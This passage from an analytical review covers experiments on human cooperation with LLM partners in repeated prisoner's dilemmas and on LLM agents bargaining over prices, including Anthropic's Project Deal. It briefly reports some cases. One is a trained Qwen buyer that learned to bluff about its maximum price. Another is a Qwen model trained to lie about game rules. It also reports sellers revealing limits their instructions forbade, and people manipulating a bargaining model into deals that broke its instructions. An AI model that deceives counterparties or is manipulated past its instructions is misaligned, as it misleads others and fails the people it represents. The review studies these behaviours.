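In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) paired people with a machine that could both talk and retaliate. The 234 participants, recruited at two British universities, each played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round, so games lasted five rounds on average. The payoffs were T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0, and participants earned 8 pence for each point in one randomly chosen game.

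Three groups played GPT-5.2, an OpenAI reasoning model, and knew that their partner was an AI chatbot. The model started every game with no memory of the previous ones. One group could not chat, another chatted once before each game, and the third chatted before every round. A fourth group played other people and chatted before every round.

| Partner and chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated | Games in which cooperation broke down | Breakdowns in which the human defected first |
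|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 45% | 64% | 99.6% |
| GPT-5.2, one chat before the game | 84% | 81% | 27% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% | 32% | 95.0% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 76% | 69% | – | – |

Without chat, GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in 98 to 100 percent of games, while participants did so in 50 to 65 percent. A single chat before the game raised participants' cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further chats added almost nothing.

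Anwar and Georgalos estimated statistically which textbook strategies best fitted the play. For GPT-5.2 without chat, the estimates put 90 percent of the weight on tit-for-tat. For the people playing against it, they put 40 percent on always defecting and 40 percent on grim trigger.

Always defecting against GPT-5.2 earned less than cooperating. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 37 points in the first round and 17 in each later one, an average of 21 points a round, compared with 30 for steady cooperation. Over an average game, the defector earns 45 points, or £3.60, less than a steady cooperator. Tit-for-tat averages 13.6 points a round against such a player, so GPT-5.2 also did badly in these games. A self-interested person who knew its strategy would have cooperated, and some participants seem to have worked this out. Both sides cooperated in 34 percent of rounds over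 the first three games and in 52 percent over the last three.

It is hard to tell how many of the defectors were exploiters, because someone who defects in the first round may be hoping to take advantage of a cooperative machine or may be afraid that it will defect. Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected or run a group in which people played each other without chat.

They nevertheless describe the frequent defections as consistent with the machine penalty. The closest human comparison suggests the opposite, since Dvorak and Fehrler, whose design they followed, found that people without chat cooperated with one another in only 26 percent of rounds. But those games included random errors that made cooperation riskier, so the two percentages are not directly comparable.

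GPT-5.2 also punished for longer than people did. Without chat, it answered a defection with 2.4 rounds of punishment on average, and in roughly 60 percent of cases it continued until the game ended. People retaliated in 32 to 72 percent of cases, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds.

Anwar and Georgalos think GPT-5.2 resembles GPT-4, which never cooperated again after a single defection in Akata's games. But GPT-4's partner had gone back to cooperating, while many of GPT-5.2's partners kept defecting. Tit-for-tat would also have punished those partners at length.

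### What people learned from the chat

GPT-5.2 used the chat to explain how it would respond to a defection. In 98 percent of the games with a single chat, it stated a recognisable rule, most often tit-for-tat, and in more than 95 percent it threatened punishment. Participants made a threat in only 11 percent. They therefore learned from one conversation that the AI intended to cooperate and that exploiting it would not benefit them. The experiment cannot show which of these mattered more, or whether a friendly chat with no threat would have worked as well.

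The chat also changed how the AI responded to defection. Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats. According to their breakdown by speaker, GPT-5.2 made nearly all of these statements, including about 418 of the 441 conditional promises in the games with a single chat and about 544 of the 558 threats in the games with a chat before every round.

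The finding about threats is thus mostly about the AI. It is based on 108 cases in which a player made a threat just after the partner had defected. The player then defected in half of these cases and cooperated in the rest. Cooperating did not always mean going back on the threat, since a message such as "if you do that again, I will defect" gives the partner another chance.

As with generous tit-for-tat, such leniency can be safe up to a point. With these payoffs, a constant defector facing an agent that forgives each defection with probability q averages

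0.2 × 37 + 0.8 × (17 + 20q) = 21 + 16q

points a round. This exceeds the 30 points from mutual cooperation when q is above 0.56. If GPT-5.2 forgave half of all defections, a constant defector would average 29 points, so exploiting it would still not quite pay. A sample of 108 cases is too small to show that its true rate was below the limit. It also doesn't reveal what a participant who deliberately used the chat to obtain forgiveness could have gained.

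Once people could chat, they treated the AI at least as well as they treated each other. They cooperated with it in 85 percent of rounds and with other people in 76 percent, though the gap had shrunk to 3 points by the last three games and could be due to chance. Anwar and Georgalos also estimated the strategies used in these two groups. Tit-for-tat was the most common against people, at 40 percent, but did not appear against the AI, where the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation, also at 40 percent.

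That contrast may be weak evidence about people's willingness to retaliate against a machine, because only 16 percent of rounds in the AI group came after a defection. In the rest, unconditional cooperation, tit-for-tat and grim trigger all prescribe the same move.

The groups also differed in chat time and location. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but 40 seconds to chat with each other, and their messages to each other were typically two words long and contained no threats. The researchers ran the human-partner group and the group without chat in Birmingham, and the other two in Lancaster. A difference between the two student populations could explain a gap of a few points, but probably not the 35-point effect of chat.

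### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* that people do not cooperate with every agent that talks well, so conversation alone does not remove the penalty. The researchers recruited 1,152 students in China to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner in every round. The two players exchanged four messages before choosing. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 80 and the cooperator got 10.

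Some participants played other people. The rest played GPT-4 agents with one of three personas, which differed only in a short passage of the prompt:

- The cooperative agent aimed to raise both players' payoffs and cared about its partner's feelings.
- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The fair agent aimed to maximise its own payoff but also valued fairness and its partner's interests, though less than its own.

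Participants cooperated with fair agents about as often as with people. They cooperated less with cooperative agents, by about half a standard deviation, and less still with selfish agents, by almost a full standard deviation. The result for cooperative agents is the most relevant to exploitability. Participants defected against these agents even though the agents nearly always cooperated and kept their promises, and even though participants rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners.

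Each such defection gave the participant 10 points more than mutual cooperation would have, and the agent 60 fewer. Many of these defections broke a promise, because players of every kind often agreed in the chat to cooperate. Participants broke these agreements more often with agents than with people, though less often with fair agents than with the other two types.

It is less clear why the fair agents did better. They sometimes broke agreements, and Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most with agents that did so occasionally. The researchers interpret this as a sign of strong reciprocity, which is a willingness to cooperate and a readiness to stop when others do not cooperate.

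However, the study did not assign agents to break promises at different rates. The fair persona also changed what the agents wrote and how often they reached an agreement. An agent may also have broken its promise because the participant's messages made the participant seem untrustworthy. Better writing does not explain the result, since participants rated the cooperative agents' messages even more highly than the fair agents'.

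Fear of retaliation is not an obvious explanation either, because participants met a new partner each time and so had no selfish reason to treat fair agents better.

Participants' beliefs about one another may have mattered more. Wang and colleagues offered a bonus for correctly guessing how often other participants cooperated, and this guess predicted a person's own cooperation better than any other answer in the survey. People who had played fair agents gave the highest estimates. Those who had played cooperative agents were split between expecting others to reciprocate the kindness and expecting them to exploit it. Participants made their guesses after the games, though, so they may have based them on their own behaviour.

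### Separating the label from the behaviour

Strictly, a machine penalty is a response to knowing that the partner is a machine. Isolating it requires changing what people believe about the partner while keeping the partner's behaviour the same. The 2021 American experiments did this by making the AI cooperate at human rates. In the games with GPT-5.2, the AI and the human partners wrote different messages and played differently, so comparing them mixes the effect of people's beliefs about the partner with the effect of its behaviour.

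Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with participants who knew only that their partner might be a machine or a person. Fair agents again drew as much cooperation as people did, and cooperative agents again drew less. Some participants may have guessed whether their partner was a machine, but the result suggests that people exploit unconditional cooperation partly because it has no conditions, and not only because it comes from a machine.

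*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants played with bots labeled as either human or AI. Each bot always cooperated, played tit-for-tat or never cooperated. In a prisoner's dilemma, nearly half of the participants expected cooperation and cooperated themselves, slightly more under the AI label than under the human one. Only about 10 to 20 percent defected while expecting their partner to cooperate. The AI label evidently does not always produce the penalty that Karpus's team found in one-shot games.

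The effect of the label is harder to isolate in longer games. In *When Trust Collides* (2025), each participant plays 50 rounds against a language model introduced as a person, 50 against one introduced as a rule-based program and 50 against one introduced as a language model. But the model can see the participant's choices and adapt to them. If people defect more against a partner they are told is a machine, the model will probably defect more in return, so its behaviour will differ between labels. Only the first round of each block gives a clean comparison, because the model has nothing to react to yet.

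None of these experiments separates the effect of talk from the effect of the threat of retaliation. GPT-5.2 retaliated whether or not people could chat with it, and when they could, it almost always said it would. A direct test would need four versions of the same agent in the same repeated game. Two would promise only to cooperate, and two would also threaten to retaliate. Within each pair, one would punish defection and the other would not. If people cooperated just as much with the version that neither threatened nor punished, a company could safely deploy a purely kind agent. The way people treated GPT-4's cooperative persona suggests that they would cooperate less with that version.

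## Concessions, anchors and emotional pressure in bargaining

An agent that bargains over a price can lose most of the surplus by agreeing when the other side asks for more, even if the other side never defects, breaks a promise or lies. An accommodating agent may concede too early, let the other side's opening price set the range, or give in to an emotional appeal.

### One bicycle, three ways to overpay

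The seller of the used bicycle described earlier will take no less than $60, and the buyer will pay no more than $100. Suppose the agent is the buyer. The seller asks for $100, the agent offers $60, and each side then moves $5 a round towards the other. They meet at $80 after four rounds, and each gains $20.

If the agent moves $15 a round while the seller still moves $5, they meet at $90 after two rounds.

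The agent might instead set its first offer $40 below the seller's asking price. If the seller opens at $110, the agent offers $70, and if both then concede in equal steps of $5, they meet at $90, halfway between the two openings. Each extra dollar on the asking price adds a dollar to the final price. An agent that always opened at $60 would pay $85 to the same seller.

Finally, the two sides might reach $80 in the ordinary way. The seller then says she is behind on her rent and needs $90, and the agent pays it.

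| Buyer's behaviour | Seller opens | Buyer opens | Agreed price | Buyer gains | Seller gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the seller's concessions | $100 | $60 | $80 | $20 | $20 |
| Concedes three times as fast | $100 | $60 | $90 | $10 | $30 |
| Opens $40 below any asking price | $110 | $70 | $90 | $10 | $30 |
| Adds $10 after an appeal | $100 | $60 | $90 | $10 | $30 |

The errors add up. An agent that anchors on a $110 opening price and also concedes three times as fast pays $100, which is its limit. If it also gives in to an emotional appeal, it exceeds that limit.

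Every dollar the agent loses goes to the seller. A soft bargainer therefore lacks the protection that Forgiver has in a long prisoner's dilemma, where an opponent gains almost nothing by exploiting it.

A researcher also can't tell from the agreed price which error the agent made, because all three lead to $90. The researcher has to follow the offers from turn to turn.

### Giving ground without getting anything back

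In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tracked the offers in car negotiations between a buyer and a seller that both ran on Qwen3-235B. The two had to agree on ten terms, including the price, model, delivery date and warranty, and each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some conditions, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted. They ran 100 negotiations per condition and scored each side's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal.

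| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller that the buyer badly wanted a particular model raised the buyer's score by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044, even though a seller can use that knowledge to charge more. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, but the seller's loss is less than two and could be chance. When the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost 0.016.

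The buyer's gain may be smaller than it looks, because more negotiations failed when only the seller was informed. If the scores cover only completed deals, as in the team's second experiment, counting failures as zero removes the buyer's gain. The buyer then averages 0.57 with an uninformed seller and 0.56 with an informed one, while the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31. The information did not help the seller under either scoring method.

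The agents understood what the other side wanted. By the middle of a negotiation, about 70 percent of the preferences that informed buyers attributed to the seller were correct and among the seller's top five. But when an agent moved towards what it thought the other side wanted, the same offer usually left its own top priorities no better off or worse off. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer's choice prevailed in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior were not compensated through the price. On average, it differed by less than $1,000 from the price when the buyer conceded.

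Cosentino and colleagues also compared 123 agreed prices for sedans with the first price either side named. The final price followed the opening price closely and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this. In the prompt, the researchers told both agents "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal better than their walk-away point beat no deal. But they also told them not to give things away without getting something back, and repeated this advice more strongly to informed agents. When the researchers later required each agent to write down a concession and a matching demand before every offer, failed negotiations among informed agents rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals became no more efficient.

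In one example, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller then planned to include accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Each proposal was a sensible trade, but the seller's would have lowered the allowance the buyer had just asked for.

### When agents concede, and whether leverage matters

People who bargain well usually hold their position for a while, concede over a few turns and then hold again. Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, measured this pattern by fitting a curve to each side's offers:

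y = d + b tanh(ax − c),

where x is the turn and y is the offer. The curve is S-shaped, flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Half the total distance the negotiator moves is b, and a sets how abruptly the movement happens. The centre of the range is d, and c shifts the steep part earlier or later.

The researchers call the peak rate of concession burstiness and calculate it as |a| × b, after rescaling both numbers to lie between 0 and 1. Their Concession-Rigidity Index is

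CRI = 1 − 1.32/(|a|T),

where T is the number of rounds and 1.32/|a| is the length of the steep part. In a six-round negotiation with a = 1, the steep part lasts 1.32 rounds and the index is 0.78. With a = 0.3 it lasts 4.4 rounds and the index is 0.27, which describes a negotiator who concedes steadily almost throughout.

The test case was a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. Four small OpenAI models each played 100 negotiations against themselves, and the human figures came from an earlier experiment with the same house. These are the results for negotiations in ordinary language:

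| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of surplus | Buyer's rigidity | Seller's rigidity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.22 | 0.74 |

People split the surplus evenly, while the model sellers gave most or all of it away. Among buyers, people scored 0.39 for burstiness and the models scored between 0.18 and 0.29. Among sellers, people and models all scored about 0.5.

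Neither measure shows which side got the worse deal. GPT-4.1 mini's buyer had almost no rigidity, which Shah and colleagues interpret as over-compliance, yet it bought the house at the lowest possible price. GPT-4o mini's seller was more rigid than the human sellers and gained nothing. The index describes when an agent concedes, so an agent that times its concessions sensibly can still end up with a bad price.

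The buyers' instructions may also have contributed to their success. The published buyer prompts give a target price of $225,000, which is also the seller's minimum. A buyer that kept returning to this figure may simply have been following its prompt. The sellers' mistakes are clearer, because several models revealed their minimum price early even though their instructions forbade it.

Shah's team then varied each side's bargaining power. A strong party had good alternatives and plenty of time, and a weak one had neither. For example, the weak buyer had young children, a cramped apartment and no other house under consideration. The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the prompt also included details of the house and recent sales nearby.

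| Scenario | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 226.3 |
| Weak seller | 232.5 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Strong buyer | 230.0 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 235.0 |
| Weak buyer | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 233.8 |
| Both weak | 233.8 | 235.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| Both strong | 230.0 | 233.8 | 225.0 | 225.0 |

A stronger seller should get a higher price, and a stronger buyer should pay less. GPT-4.1 mini showed the expected difference between strong and weak buyers but none between strong and weak sellers. GPT-4o mini always settled at the seller's minimum, and GPT-4.1 nano almost always at the buyer's maximum. The effect was reversed with o4-mini, where a desperate seller got $8,700 more than one under no pressure.

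Removing the details of the house changed many of these prices by several thousand dollars, although both sides' limits stayed the same. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, settled at $225,000 in all six scenarios. A company that gave such an agent a strong alternative offer could not rely on the agent to use it.

### Models that out-bargain other models

Self-play shows how a model divides the surplus with a copy of itself. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) paired different models to see which ones gain at others' expense. They used NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games (Bianchi and colleagues, 2024), and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

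In the price game, an item cost the seller 40 units and was worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played 120 games in each role, 20 against every model including itself. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles. Claude was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did worst, although it scores close to GPT-4.1 on general benchmarks.

Gemini also led in the other two games. In one, a proposer offers a split and the other player can accept it or keep negotiating, but both get nothing if they never agree. As proposer, Gemini kept an average of 83.35 against GPT-4.1 mini, apparently out of 100. In the other game, where players swap resources, Gemini did best when it moved first.

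Ríos and colleagues looked for an explanation in the opening prices. In 100 further self-play games with varying costs and valuations, the seller's opening price strongly predicted the final price. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 means that a higher opening price always went with a higher final price. Sellers also tended to open at round numbers such as 50, regardless of what the item had cost them.

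However, Gemini followed opening prices more closely than Claude did and still won more, so anchoring in self-play cannot by itself explain which model dominates. The correlation is also hard to interpret, because the researchers expressed the opening and final prices as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's valuation. If every game opened at 50 and closed at 48, random changes in cost and valuation would still move the two positions up and down together. Sellers that open high may also concede slowly, in which case a high opening would predict a high final price without causing it.

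The evidence shows that agents often settle near the first price, which is consistent with the bicycle buyer that bases its offer on the seller's asking price. Assigning the opening price at random would test whether it changes the result, but no one has done this yet.

### Begging, anger and stubbornness

Bianchi and colleagues also used NegotiationArena for an early test of emotional pressure, in which they prompted agents to use tactics such as feigned desperation or aggression. According to Shah and colleagues, these tactics raised payoffs by up to 20 percent. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer findings are more complicated.

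In *Deal Me Maybe*, Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) assigned emotions to buyer and seller agents negotiating over 350 real products. The five models, which included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each played both roles. In half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost, so agents that respected their limits could reach a deal at most 50 percent of the time.

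Sellers lowered their prices almost three times as fast for angry buyers as for happy ones, but the angry agents almost never accepted these concessions. They reached a deal in only 0.4 percent of negotiations, compared with 28.9 percent for happy buyers and 15.3 percent for buyers with no assigned emotion. Fearful buyers got the largest discounts, averaging 17.4 percent off the retail price, but reached a deal in only 3.5 percent of negotiations. Counting failed negotiations as zero discount, the average discount was about 0.6 percent for fearful buyers, 1.3 percent for neutral ones and 2.9 percent for happy ones.

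### A buyer before and after training

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer and then exposed it to emotional sellers. The buyer was Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open-weight model, and it practised against a fixed copy of itself that could not sell below cost. Each negotiation lasted at most six rounds and earned the buyer a score of

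(budget − price) / |budget − cost|.

A buyer scores 1 if it pays only the seller's cost, and 0 if it pays its whole budget or reaches no deal. An offer above the budget ends the negotiation with a score of −1.

One product was a bottle of cologne with a list price of $70. The buyer's budget was $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24, leaving a surplus of $32.76. Before training, the buyer opened at $50 and the seller asked for $60. In its private reasoning, the buyer described $60 as within its $56 budget. The buyer then offered $56 and said this was its maximum. The seller accepted and took the entire surplus.

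After training, the buyer opened at $10. The seller said it could not go below $30, refused $25 and asked for $35. The buyer replied that it could go no higher than $30, although it could have paid $26 more, and the seller accepted. The buyer kept $26, or 79 percent of the surplus. Training for points had taught it to bluff, much as training in Trust-and-Split had taught another Qwen model to lie about the rules.

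As it learned, the buyer first made its opening offers so low that sellers walked away, then raised them, and eventually lowered them again while still reaching a deal about 90 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues tested it on 128 new products against four kinds of seller. One had no special instructions, one begged for a better price, one insulted and threatened the buyer, and one refused almost every offer. The table gives each buyer's average score, with the share of feasible deals it reached in brackets.

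| Seller | Buyer before training | Buyer after training | GPT-5.4, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01 (73%) | 0.77 (92%) | 0.40 (92%) |
| Begging | −0.02 (59%) | 0.70 (77%) | 0.38 (89%) |
| Insulting | −0.16 (35%) | 0.50 (73%) | 0.23 (64%) |
| Unyielding | −0.37 (1%) | 0.12 (40%) | 0.03 (7%) |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The paper's main table of hostile sellers gives the same scores for both versions of the Qwen buyer but lower ones for GPT-5.4, 0.13 against the insulting seller and about zero against the unyielding one. The discrepancy affects the paper's claims. In the main table, the trained buyer took more than three times GPT-5.4's share of the surplus from insulting sellers and more than eight times its share from unyielding ones. In the appendix, these ratios are about two and four. The appendix's standard errors suggest that GPT-5.4 played 256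 negotiations against each of these two sellers instead of 512, so the tables may report different runs.

Another problem is that the paper's figures for the share of surplus captured probably count failed negotiations as zero, even though the paper defines this share as an average over completed deals. It reports a share of 0.70 for the trained buyer against begging sellers. But that buyer completed only 77 percent of feasible deals and still averaged 0.70 overall, so its average per completed deal must have been about 0.91.

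Begging does not appear to have made the trained buyer more generous. It took about 91 percent of the surplus in deals with begging sellers, compared with 84 percent in deals with ordinary ones, and its average score fell because it made fewer deals. Liu and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' low scores against begging sellers to artificial empathy, but GPT-5.4 scored nearly as low against ordinary sellers (0.40) as against begging ones (0.38), a difference that could easily be chance.

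Insults and stubbornness from the seller lowered every buyer's score much more. These tests do not isolate the effect of emotion, though, because telling the seller to be harsh or immovable may also have changed the prices it would accept. The unyielding seller had explicit instructions to refuse nearly everything.

The training carried over to a stronger opponent. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer scored 0.41, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer scored 0.18. However, all of these sellers were fixed, and nobody trained a seller to exploit the new buyer, which might have a weakness such as raising its offers after every refusal.

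### People bargaining with models

Very few experiments measure what a person gains by bargaining directly with a model. In an early study, *Negotiating with LLMs* (2023), 41 people of all ages haggled over a price with a language model. The prices they achieved varied widely, which the study attributes to differences in people's skill at dealing with such models. Some people also manipulated the model into deals that broke its instructions or made no economic sense. A company that deploys such an agent therefore has to worry more about its most skilful customers than about its average customer.

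Later studies leave open whether people can outdo a model in bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared 216 people with models in games where several players traded chips. GPT-4o and the human players each achieved between 54 and 69 percent of the greatest possible surplus, while Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45 percent. But people and models played in separate groups, so the study did not test them against each other.

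In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players faced one opponent labelled AI and one labelled human. Those who made a two-player deal with the AI kept 5.370 points on average, and those who made one with the human kept 5.255. After adjustment, players who dealt with the human kept 0.179 points less (95 percent confidence interval from 0.386 less to 0.027 more). Players may have bargained slightly harder with the opponent labelled AI, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison covers only the deals that players chose to make, so it cannot show what they would have earned with the other partner.

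### Softness and lack of skill

Some of these losses resemble excessive forgiveness, in that the agent understands the situation and could hold out but concedes anyway. Cosentino's sellers knew what the buyer wanted and handed it over without payment. GPT-5.4 stayed within its budget and reached as many deals with ordinary sellers as the trained Qwen buyer did, but took only about half as much of the surplus, so its extra concessions did not lead to more agreements. Against a GPT-5.4 seller they did, and it closed 91 percent of feasible deals compared with the trained buyer's 75 percent, but it still scored less than half as much.

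More capable models can still be soft in this way. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), GPT-5.2 was a more reliable buyer than GPT-4o mini but left more of the surplus to the seller ($2,823 compared with $1,699). Stronger models do sometimes win. Gemini did in Ríos's games, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports the same of Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a market where agents traded people's belongings.

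Other losses are plain mistakes. The untrained Qwen buyer treated $60 as within a budget of $56, and it made offers above its budget in 10 percent of negotiations with ordinary sellers and 37 percent with unyielding ones. Kindness also doesn't explain why a seller reveals its minimum price, or why o4-mini gets a better price for a desperate seller than for a comfortable one.

Software can prevent many of these mistakes without changing the model, by blocking any offer beyond the agent's limit and keeping that limit out of its messages. Soft bargaining is harder to prevent, because a price of $90 for the bicycle breaks no rule. Cosentino's written trade plans failed to fix it, though a fixed schedule of concessions might work better. Training worked on both problems for Liu's buyer. Offers above the budget almost disappeared within the first few of 60 training steps, while the buyer's share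 of the surplus was still rising near the end.

A developer could distinguish the problems by telling a buyer agent that the seller's true minimum price for the bicycle is $60. If the agent then bargains the price down towards $60, it had lacked that information or the skill to infer it. If it still agrees to $90, better information will not help, and the developer has to change what the agent is trying to achieve.

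## Markets where agents trade for people

When an agent trades for a customer, bargaining badly loses the customer's money rather than points in a laboratory game, and the customer may never learn what a better agent would have paid.

### A classified market run by Claude

In December 2025, Anthropic set up a week-long market called Project Deal for 69 employees in its San Francisco office, and published the results in April 2026. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend and traded on the company's Slack without asking its owner for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

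The company ran four versions of this market at the same time. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants did not know about this difference until they had completed a survey. They exchanged goods only according to the deals made in one all-Opus market, so nobody lost real money by having a weaker agent.

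The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

| Outcome | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
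| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

The price effects are uncertain, with p-values that imply 95 percent confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers. The estimates may also be too high, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones. But the median item sold for $12, so even a difference of two or three dollars is large relative to the price. At about five deals per person, a weaker agent would have cost its owner somewhat more than $10, plus the value of the deals it missed.

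Anthropic also reports that items sold for $24.18 on average when Opus sold to Haiku and $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect on buyers, probably because the two averages cover different items.

The sale of a lab-grown ruby suggests how the weaker agents lost money. Opus asked for $60, and competing buyers bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked for $40 and accepted $35 after a buyer haggled. The asking prices account for $20 of the $30 difference. Haiku may have misjudged the ruby's value, in which case harder bargaining would have recovered only a few dollars.

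### Bargaining instructions and unnoticed losses

Some participants told their agents to bargain hard. Their items sold for about $6 more than other sellers' items, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for this, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit for sellers. Buyers who gave their agents this instruction paid an estimated $0.56 more than other buyers, which could easily be chance.

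This is weak evidence that instructions to bargain hard don't work. The p-value for buyers implies an effect anywhere from saving about $3 to losing $4 or $5, so the instruction could have saved as much as switching from Haiku to Opus. Participants also chose their own instructions, and people who ask for hard bargaining may want to buy different things.

Other participants wanted an agent that didn't bargain hard. One said it was important to "be thought of as nice and not a haggler" because he was trading with coworkers. An agent that gives up a few dollars for him is doing what he wants, although its sales record would look the same as that of an agent that gives in too easily.

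People did not clearly notice when they had a weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated the fairness of individual deals at an average of 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku. At least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant, so some may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect.

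The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes Claude. They traded small items with colleagues, and the company did not make the market especially competitive. A business with more at stake might search much harder for an agent's weaknesses.

In Anthropic's later *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded books for employees in six offices. The researchers then re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again mattered more than the instructions. But the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their owners' tastes. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its owner's on 61 percent of pairs, compared with an average of 50 percent for guessing.

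Instructions mattered more when people wrote them themselves. In *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025), people wrote instructions for buyer and seller agents, and results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. Who had written the instructions often mattered more than the information or code the agents shared. In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed everyone, which may have evened out differences in people's skill at instructing an agent.

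### When one agent is stronger

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) simulated sales of real products, including phones, cars and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. The researchers told the buyer to get the lowest price and stay within its budget, and the seller to get the highest price without selling below cost.

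Nine models played both roles against one another and against themselves. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of unequal strength using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and GPT-3.5, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B as the weak ones. They compared 39 cases in which every pairing reached a deal. The last column below applies each pairing's average discount to a Toyota Camry from the dataset, with a retail price of $26,995 and a wholesale cost of $21,596.

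| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in average payment | Seller's profit on the Camry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% | $4,592 |
| Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% | $4,551 |
| Qwen 14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% | $4,028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% | $715 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 7B | 13.1% | −8% | $1,865 |
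| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 14B | 11.3% | −7% | $2,357 |

Weak sellers lost far more than weak buyers. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 earns 14 percent less as a seller, measured by the payment it receives rather than its profit. Most of that payment covers the cost of the car, so GPT-3.5 would make about four fifths less profit on the Camry than DeepSeek-R1. A buyer represented by GPT-3.5 would pay $842 more than one represented by DeepSeek-R1.

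An agent's size does not reliably predict how well it bargains. Within the Qwen family, larger versions got better deals in both roles, but across companies, bargaining strength correlated much more strongly with scores on a general knowledge test (0.93) than with size (0.53). *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also found no consistently strong link with size.

### Broken budgets

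Zhu and colleagues gave each buyer one of five budgets, from 20 percent above the retail price to 20 percent below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the right result was no deal.

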